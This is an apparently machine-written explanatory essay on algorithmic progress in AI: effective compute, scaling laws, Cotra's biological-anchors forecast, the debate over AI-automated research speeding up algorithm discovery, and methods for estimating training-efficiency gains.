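# Automated search for better AI algorithms and what it means for AI forecasts

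## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in algorithms, training methods or data that lets a model reach the same ability with less computing power. It is one of two main reasons AI systems get better, the other being that developers use more computing power to train them. Examples include filtering web text before training and adopting the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Language models can now write and run code to test such ideas, and forecasters disagree about how much this could speed up AI development.

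The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because algorithmic progress also includes better data. In a February 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho prefers "software progress" and suspects that better data accounts for much of the measured improvement. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025) likewise describes two ways to make progress. Developers can generate or prune data to suit training better, or they can find algorithms that learn more from each example or cost less to run than transformers.

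### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it depends mainly on the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the number of tokens D (the word fragments the model processes in training). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates training compute C as C ≈ 6 × N × D. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

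Loss is the usual measure of how well such a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a test text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this scaling law in a form equivalent to

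L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot remove, k is a constant and α sets how quickly extra compute pays off. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor forms a straight line with slope −α.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found that α was about 0.050. At that value, ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The line can't be extended indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues point out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description whose slope can differ between ranges of compute.

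### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose a new training method lowers the loss by about 5%, from 3.00 to 2.84, with no change in compute. Under the scaling law above, the old method would need three times as much compute to reach the same loss, so the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in general form:

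1. Train a model with compute C by the old method, as efficiently as that method allows, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C plus the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that second performance.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The estimated gain from a new method depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a model on human examples and preferences, improved instruction following as much as multiplying training compute by more than 3,900, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. The gain can also depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches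 the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the new method shifts the whole scaling curve sideways. If f grows with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a small experiment will understate the gain in a large run.

Effective compute combines the gain with the hardware effort:

E = A × C

Here C is the training compute, A is the compute-equivalent gain of current methods over a fixed reference method, and E is the compute the reference method would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early example in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and image classifiers became about 25 times more efficient to train. They multiplied the two to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this estimate speculative, partly because it applies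 a gain measured on image recognition to large runs in other fields.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log A + log C

so the growth rates of A and C, measured in logarithms, add. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which is 2.04 doublings. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, that adds 1.58 doublings. Effective compute then grows by 3.62 doublings, or about 12-fold, a year.

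If AI "doubles the pace" of algorithmic progress, it doubles the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so a factor of 3 becomes 9, not 6. Effective compute would then double 5.21 times a year instead of 3.62. Total progress by this measure would be about 1.4 times as fast, because hardware spending would still grow at the same rate.

Published estimates use both yearly factors and halving times. If the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of *a* each year, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *a*. A factor of 3 per year, for example, gives a halving time of about 7.6 months.

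| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Halving time | Compute still needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 1/8 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 1/27 |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | 1/125 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1/1,000 |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 1/216,000 |

The combined doubling or halving time of two trends comes from adding their rates, not their times. Compute that grows 4.1-fold a year doubles every 5.9 months. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the same rule to combine gains in parameter and data efficiency, and estimate a halving time of roughly 8 months for 2012 to 2023.

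### Three meanings of efficiency

A falling compute requirement can refer to new abilities, to old abilities, or to the cost of using a model after training.

Frontier efficiency measures how much more compute older methods would have needed to reach abilities that no earlier system had. It is the A that belongs in E = A × C. No one can observe it directly, because no developer trained a 2012-style network on a 2018 budget. Researchers estimate it by training old-style models at several affordable sizes, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating. The first system to reach an ability may already include a large gain in frontier efficiency. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, but that figure excludes AlexNet's own improvement on its predecessors. They also guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to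 match AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken a thousand times more compute.

Catch-up efficiency measures how little compute a later developer needs to match an ability that already exists. It is much easier to measure, because it takes only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the results. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. They can also use the stronger model to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That figure leaves out the compute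 used to train the teacher, and distillation alone would not have let anyone surpass the teacher with the same compute. A catch-up rate is therefore a poor proxy for A. However, Scher notes that if returns to compute diminish steeply at the frontier, a better algorithm there replaces a very large amount of compute.

A single improvement can help leaders and followers at once. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish the access effect, where reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, from the performance effect, where a given investment yields more performance. They measure investment in dollars, so both effects also include gains from cheaper hardware. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and better algorithms explain only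 part of that fall.

Running efficiency, or inference efficiency, is the cost of using a finished model. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that generating a token takes about 2 × N operations, where N is the number of parameters. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training tokens leaves training compute unchanged but halves the compute needed to generate each token, so training efficiency and running efficiency can diverge. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. It measures the cost of running the whole benchmark rather than the cost per token, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

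The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating that factor of 3 as confirmation of the similar rate that Ho and colleagues found for training. It compares three published halving times of 6 to 8 months and argues that their agreement is a coincidence, because two concern training, while the third concerns running models and mostly reflects distilling large models into small ones. Running efficiency still matters for automated research, since more efficient models let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

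### Automated search and current models

In automated search, a program repeatedly proposes candidate algorithms, tests each with an automatic score and builds on the best. The candidates may be network designs, training methods or pieces of code. The method is older than today's language models. EfficientNet, a 2019 image classifier, needed 1.8 times less training compute than its predecessor to match AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown credit automated search with part of that gain.

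"Current models" here means systems that write code and run experiments but do not match a human researcher across the whole job. AI systems were still at this level in November 2026. The evaluation group METR thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate the company's AI research and development, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized another METR finding as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

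### Three meanings of acceleration

The claim that such systems could "accelerate sharply" the improvement of algorithms might mean a one-time jump, a lasting higher rate, or a rate that keeps rising. The table shows the lead in efficiency that three hypothetical cases would have over a baseline in which algorithms improve 3-fold a year. In the first, a search finds a 10-fold gain at the start, and progress then returns to the baseline rate. In the second, the pace doubles permanently. In the third, the pace starts at the baseline and rises by half each year.

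| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump of 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| Pace doubled for good | 3 times | 27 times | 243 times |
| Pace rising by half each year | none | 7 times | about 8,000 times |

The jump brings forward about two years of ordinary progress and then adds nothing more. Its effect is the largest of all the cases in the first year and the smallest in the fifth. The case that matters most in the end has no noticeable effect at first.

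One well-measured discovery, tested at the scale of real training runs, is enough to show a one-time jump. Showing a lasting increase in the rate of progress takes a series of discoveries, long enough to establish that the search has not just found the easy ones. The two are hard to tell apart in records of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times steeper afterwards, but several curves with a continuously rising rate did nearly as well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Anthropic had earlier reported a one-time jump on its internal capability index, but as more data came in it concluded that a change of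 slope fits better, according to the Mythos 5.2 system card as quoted by Mowshowitz.

These measure ability, not efficiency. Ability can improve faster because a company trains on more compute or lets its models work longer on each answer, even if A grows no faster than before. Attributing the change to algorithms therefore requires knowing how much compute was used.

A rate that keeps rising is the hardest of the three to establish from a trend line, because in its early years it looks much like a steady one. The case for it depends on better algorithms producing better or more numerous automated researchers, and on those researchers more than making up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

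## The argument that forecasts underestimate algorithm development

Some writers argue that AI forecasts leave out this feedback between better algorithms and better automated researchers, so their predicted dates for advanced AI are too late. Nathan Helm-Burger made this case in debates on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write. He expected larger language models to become just good enough to help with AI research. Many copies of them would then find better algorithms, models trained with those algorithms would be better researchers, and the cycle would repeat over months or years. In *A path to human autonomy*, he judged it very likely that within 15 years such self-improvement would raise the largest models well above average human intelligence.

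The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much more efficient learning algorithms exist. The usual evidence is that people learn from far less data than language models do.
2. Finding such algorithms is largely a matter of proposing ideas, coding them and testing them.
3. Current models, though short of general human-level ability, can carry out those steps in very large numbers.
4. Forecasts extrapolate a rate of algorithmic progress that human researchers set.
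5. Forecasts therefore expect algorithms to improve too slowly.

### The comparison with the human brain

Supporters of the argument estimate that a person takes in about a billion tokens of language before adulthood. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens processes 50,000 times as much. The count leaves out what a child sees and touches and whatever evolution built into the brain, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better learning methods are possible.

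A method that learns from less data may not need less compute. For instance, a method that needed only a billion tokens might use far more compute on each one by training on the same text many times. It would help a developer who had run out of text, but its compute-equivalent gain could be small.

The best-known attempt to estimate the brain's compute is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She began with how much compute such a system would need with the algorithms of 2020. She made several guesses, or "anchors", each based on a comparison with biology. The table follows Epoch AI's summary of them.

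| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
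| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much compute as all nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor is the closest to the first premise, because it assumes that engineers can nearly match the brain's efficiency. Cotra gave it little weight because human-made devices often compare poorly with their natural counterparts, and because the anchor implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft, had already used enough compute for transformative AI.

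The evolution anchor is 10^13 times larger. It assumes that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Engineers do not have to search as blindly as evolution did, so 10^41 FLOP is not an estimate of the computation they would need. But the gap between the two anchors shows a weakness in the brain comparison, which is that finding an efficient learner can still take an enormous amount of computation.

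The comparison is also weak evidence of how far current algorithms fall short. Cotra put AI at about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) highlights David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of Cotra's reference points had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. The reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip.

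Supporters' second kind of evidence for the first premise is that research papers regularly report improvements of a few percent or a few tens of percent, and only rarely one as large as the transformer. About 24 improvements of 10% each would multiply to a tenfold gain if they all worked together in one training run. The dispute over the second and third premises is partly about whether they would.

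### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's forecast is also the best-documented case of an error about algorithmic progress. After estimating the compute needed for transformative AI, she projected how much developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years before levelling off, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a cap that differed between anchors. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she gave 2050 as her median.

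Cotra acknowledged that the algorithmic part of her forecast rested on little evidence. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she says she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. That trend, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, was fitted to six models. The only other systematic study she knew of was Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas of computing, most of it written before the boom in neural networks. Cotra did not examine it in detail, and relied on a colleague's reading that its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

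Cotra then chose a slower rate than the image classifiers suggested, a factor of about 1.3 a year. She reasoned that large groups of researchers could work directly on narrow problems with clear benchmarks, whereas no one could yet measure progress towards transformative AI, and that such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that some readers would think it more reasonable to choose a faster rate than the classifiers suggested.

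*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a LessWrong forecast written soon after the language model GPT-3 appeared, had already listed several faster rates from the same OpenAI research. Transformers beat a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less training compute, an efficiency gain of 3.9 times a year. The game-playing system AlphaZero matched its predecessor a year later with an eighth of the compute. These rates cover short periods around conspicuous successes, so they are weak evidence for a long-run trend. But the translation result involved transformers, the kind of network that later came to dominate the field.

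Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of it with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close. She had assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, but the later data showed a 3-fold improvement. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander concludes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

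A simplified calculation supports this. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms contribute a factor of 1.3, compute itself contributes a factor of about 2.8. The first three rows of the table keep that figure fixed and change only the algorithmic rate. The last column gives the time needed for a trillion-fold rise in effective compute, which is Alexander's rough figure for the increase required.

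| Assumption | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Time for a trillion-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| Image-classifier trend, unadjusted | 1.7 times | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 3 times | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| Epoch AI's rates for everything | 3 times | 10.7 times | 12 years |

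Cotra's actual median was later than the first row implies because her growth rates levelled off, but the proportions are still informative. Assuming slower progress than the image-classifier trend added about four years to her forecast, and the gap between that trend and the faster progress in later data added another five.

This history supports the argument less than it might seem to. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model with a term for AI that speeds up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore mattered slightly more than adding the feedback. The main input that needed correcting was how fast people were already improving algorithms, since, as Alexander notes, self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. The forecast failed because Cotra underestimated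 the rate of human progress, which is a different mistake from assuming that this rate will continue.

The episode also shows that the direction of such an error is hard to guess beforehand. Cotra expected narrow benchmarks to exaggerate progress. A commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* agreed, arguing that it is easy to reduce the compute needed for a solved task and that these reductions don't carry over to unsolved ones. The post had projected a 100- to 1,000-fold gain by 2030, and its author later added a note saying they felt less bullish. A threefold improvement every year would give a 59,000-fold gain over a decade. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already made the obvious gains on matching AlexNet, which was an easy task, while the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

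Even the figure of 3 is uncertain. Epoch AI's Ho has a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research had criticized Cotra's model as too confident because it used single values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. With a range as wide as Ho's, the model would have given much more than 8% probability to the years before 2030.

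### The objection that current models could at most double the pace

In early 2025, skeptics on LessWrong replied to Helm-Burger and others who expected a large effect. The skeptics argued that AI systems without general human-level ability might at most double the pace of research and could not increase it tenfold.

Research at an AI company includes routine programming, moderately difficult system design, coming up with new ideas, and deciding which ideas to try in a large training run. Current models help most with the programming. The decisions depend on the judgment of a few senior researchers and on the results of big experiments, which need compute that is already in use around the clock. A small test doesn't settle much, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one or conflict with the dozens of other methods in the company's training system. The skeptics added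 that if ordinary engineering were the constraint, rich companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove it.

The arithmetic behind a ceiling of this kind is simple. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. If p is one half, making that half ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, and making it instantaneous gives exactly 2. If p is 90%, the tenfold improvement gives 5.3. A limit of two thus amounts to a claim that about half the time goes on judgment and on waiting for experiments. The skeptics did not measure that share. They offered the factor of two as a guess.

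Supporters of a larger effect replied that engineers not only launch experiments but also reduce the compute they need, so faster engineering would allow more experiments with the same compute. They also said the hiring argument doesn't account for how AI workers would differ from human ones. A company would hire thousands of people who worked day and night at ten times normal speed, needed no management and cost almost nothing, if it could.

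One supporter responded to the worry that AI workers would use up the compute meant for experiments by estimating what the workers would cost. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, each writing 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year at public prices, which is comparable to a salary. Another participant replied that spending the same amount again on experiments would give each copy about $8,000 a year, enough to rent roughly one advanced chip while it waited for results. The choice is then between many unreliable researchers with one chip each and a few excellent ones who share tens of thousands of chips. Giving the chips to the excellent few seems better for refining a method that already works in large models, but it is much less clear that this is better for trying out many unfamiliar ideas.

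In his own reply, Helm-Burger accepted most of the skeptics' points about companies that make small changes to existing designs, since a small change has to be tested in a large model. But he thought the big advances would come from unfamiliar ideas in neuroscience and neglected parts of computer science, where small experiments are informative and researchers' time is the main constraint. Automated researchers would produce mostly poor ideas, but producing and discarding them would take few resources. He also guessed that companies used only about 4% of their compute for experiments. A company that stopped training large models could then run about 16 times as many, though it couldn't do so for long without falling behind on its products.

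The skeptics answered that unfamiliar ideas need more judgment. When a new kind of network performs badly, someone has to work out whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. Helm-Burger's confidence rested on hypotheses he had not yet tested. He said that if they failed, he would move his estimate for advanced AI from two or three years away to five or ten.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of artificial general intelligence. The skeptics held that a system able to improve the quality of research ideas, or to pick the best ones reliably, would already qualify. By that definition, models "short of general ability" lack research judgment, so a low ceiling follows almost automatically. The factual disagreement is over whether judgment improves gradually alongside coding skill. The skeptics saw almost no improvement in judgment from GPT-3 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning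 model, but others in the discussion strongly disagreed. The skeptics' observations end with o1, so they don't show whether the models of late 2026 have better judgment.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The first three premises are empirical claims. The premise that better algorithms exist is the safest, though it doesn't specify how much better they are. Researchers can directly check whether models can propose, code and test ideas in large numbers. The claim that discovery consists largely of those steps is the weakest, because it leaves out the judgment and the large experiments that the skeptics consider decisive.

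The fourth premise is true of some forecasts but not others. Cotra extrapolated a trend in progress made by human researchers, but Davidson's 2023 model did not, so a critic of that model has to show that its feedback term is too small.

Even where the premise holds, the forecast could overestimate or underestimate progress. Past algorithmic progress depended partly on rapid growth in the number of researchers and in experiment compute. If that growth slows, or if new improvements become harder to find, progress could fall below the trend despite help from AI. Recent trends also already include some of that help, so a forecaster who adds a full AI speed-up will count part of it twice. Cotra thought her model gave too much probability to early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation might slow progress.

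Extrapolating the past trend underestimates the pace of algorithm development only if s × d is greater than 1, where s is the research speed-up from AI beyond what the trend already includes, and d is the factor by which everything else changes the pace. If s is 2 and nothing else changes, progress is twice as fast as forecast. If harder problems and scarcer compute also reduce d to 0.4, progress is only 80% as fast as forecast.

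The "at most twofold" objection is a weaker defense of existing forecasts than it sounds. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute rises a trillion-fold in about 12 years. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress from the start and nothing else changed, the same rise would take about 8 years.

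## How fast training efficiency has improved compared with compute

These forecasts depend on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from less than 2 times to 60 times per year. Much of the spread is because researchers measured different things. Some retrained old models, some fitted equations to published results, and others tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach a given score.

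### Retraining old models

Hernandez and Brown measured this most directly, by comparing how much compute 15 image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. They calculated each model's compute by multiplying the operations per picture, the number of pictures in one pass through the training data, and the number of passes. EfficientNet, the most efficient, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the compute on each, which gives the 44-fold gain. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes but 2.6 times as much compute on each, so its gain was only 4.3-fold.

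The 44-fold gain over seven years works out to 1.7-fold a year, the trend Cotra took as her starting point. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have gained 11-fold in that time.

This method's strength is that it measures compute directly and holds the task fixed. Hernandez and Brown gave no error range, but some of their choices strongly affected the result. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) smoothly instead of in steps often raised a model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had also nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold.

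The estimated pace also depends on the performance target. Old models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes new algorithms look only slightly better, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. According to Epoch AI's summary of a later vision study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the choice of target changes the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. But Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and found almost the same rate, with efficiency doubling every 17 months instead of every 16.

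### Fitting an equation to published models

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to the results of about a hundred vision models, so they didn't have to choose a single target. They estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months is well inside that interval.

Ho and colleagues then applied the method to language models. They collected results from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. Each had a known publication date, parameter count, amount of training text and loss on one of three standard collections of text. Their equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

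L = P × N^(−α) × e^(−a × t) + Q × D^(−β) × e^(−b × t)

L, N and D are the loss, parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The first term is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from having too little text. The exponents α and β set how quickly more parameters and more text reduce those errors. The constants a and b set how quickly better algorithms and data shrink the errors each year when N and D stay the same. The constants P and Q differ between test texts. The equation has no term for a minimum loss because one could not be estimated reliably from the data.

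In the second term, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the training text by e^(b/β). The effective amount of text therefore doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years, and the effective number of parameters doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years. Adding the two growth rates, b/β and a/α, gives the growth rate for effective compute.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten best gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but the interval widens to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year. An estimate from a single equation therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

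A more basic weakness of the data is that developers adopted better methods and increased the size of training runs at the same time, so only a few pairs of models can be used to measure either effect separately. Ho and colleagues found no direct example of a gain as large as 10,000-fold, although their trend implies a larger one over nine years.

### How much came from compute

At the estimated rate, algorithms would have improved training efficiency about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, according to Ho and colleagues, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

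They also estimated how much of the improvement in the models' predictions came from compute and how much from algorithms. This is harder, because the benefit of a better algorithm depends on how much compute a developer already uses. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. By this calculation, compute contributed 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms 5% to 40%. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, larger models and more text account for 81% and algorithms for 19%. Between an early transformer and GPT-2, algorithms account for only 5%.

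That share fell over time, but algorithmic progress did not clearly slow. Ho and colleagues think the share most likely fell because companies increased their compute faster than before.

Both calculations count only the compute used to train the finished model. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the vision results, objects that researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, so the compute in the final run is a lower bound on the compute behind an advance. The commenter expects algorithmic progress to stop if compute stops growing. This objection doesn't change the measured rates, but it means forecasters can't assume that researchers would have made the same algorithmic progress with a fixed stock of chips.

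### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the equation used to estimate the rate of about 3 times a year assumes every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. In practice, some companies have better algorithms than others, and a company chooses the size of its training run partly based on how good its algorithms are.

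The bias could run in either direction. If companies with the best algorithms also train on the most text, the fit overstates the benefit of text and understates algorithmic progress. If companies with good algorithms feel less need to collect text, the fit overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes of the models Ho and colleagues studied. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the unobserved quality of algorithms produced an estimate of 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact figures depend on how much companies differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

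Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Their fit gives a β of about 0.04, whereas experiments that vary the amount of text but keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Since the rate of progress in using text is b/β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If b is 0.036, roughly what the fit implies, the effective amount of text grows 2.5-fold each year with a β of 0.04, but only 1.1-fold with a β of 0.37.

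Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low β to the size of the models in their data. A full ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Hernandez and Brown's retraining results, which don't have this bias, show efficiency in vision improving 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the language study and takes Whitfill's criticism seriously, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Ho estimates that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. At 1.1-fold a year, it would have improved only 1.6-fold over the five years. But the comparison covers one pair of models and one test, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the output of a larger model.

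### Estimates from many benchmarks

Whitfill's suggested remedy is to measure the effect of compute separately, with algorithms held fixed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did something close to this. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using 1,324 test results. Each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They then assumed that

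S = k × ln C + q

where S is a model's ability on this scale, C is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and q is the quality of its algorithms and data.

Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Each family had four models trained by the same recipe, so differences in compute explain most of the differences in ability within a family. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, q rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

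This figure is very sensitive to k. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from about 1 to 50. Other choices also matter:

| Change to the method | Estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Follow the models with the best algorithms, not the most capable ones | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Estimate k from all models, following the most capable ones | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
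| Estimate compute and date effects together in one regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |

Estimating k from all models mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better algorithms, which makes compute look more useful than it is. Estimating k within model families avoids much of this problem and gives a higher value, so the bias here is in the opposite direction to Whitfill's first-pass correction. Twelve models from one company are too few for a firm conclusion.

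Developers might also be training their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. By comparison, frontier models ordinarily improve by 0.55 units a year.

### Lines on a graph

A simpler method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. The following three models are invented, and all reach the same score.

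| Model | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Start | 10^26 | 26.0 |
| Y | Half a year later | 10^25 | 25.0 |
| Z | One year later | 4 × 10^24 | 24.6 |

For three evenly spaced points, the slope of the best-fit line is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. Here that is (24.6 − 26.0) / 1 = −1.4 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^1.4, or 25, each year.

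Suppose X's developer used extra compute to make up for poor algorithms. Without X, the slope is (24.6 − 25.0) / 0.5 = −0.8, and the estimate drops to 6 times a year. Removing only Z gives a slope of (25.0 − 26.0) / 0.5 = −2, and the estimate rises to 100 times a year.

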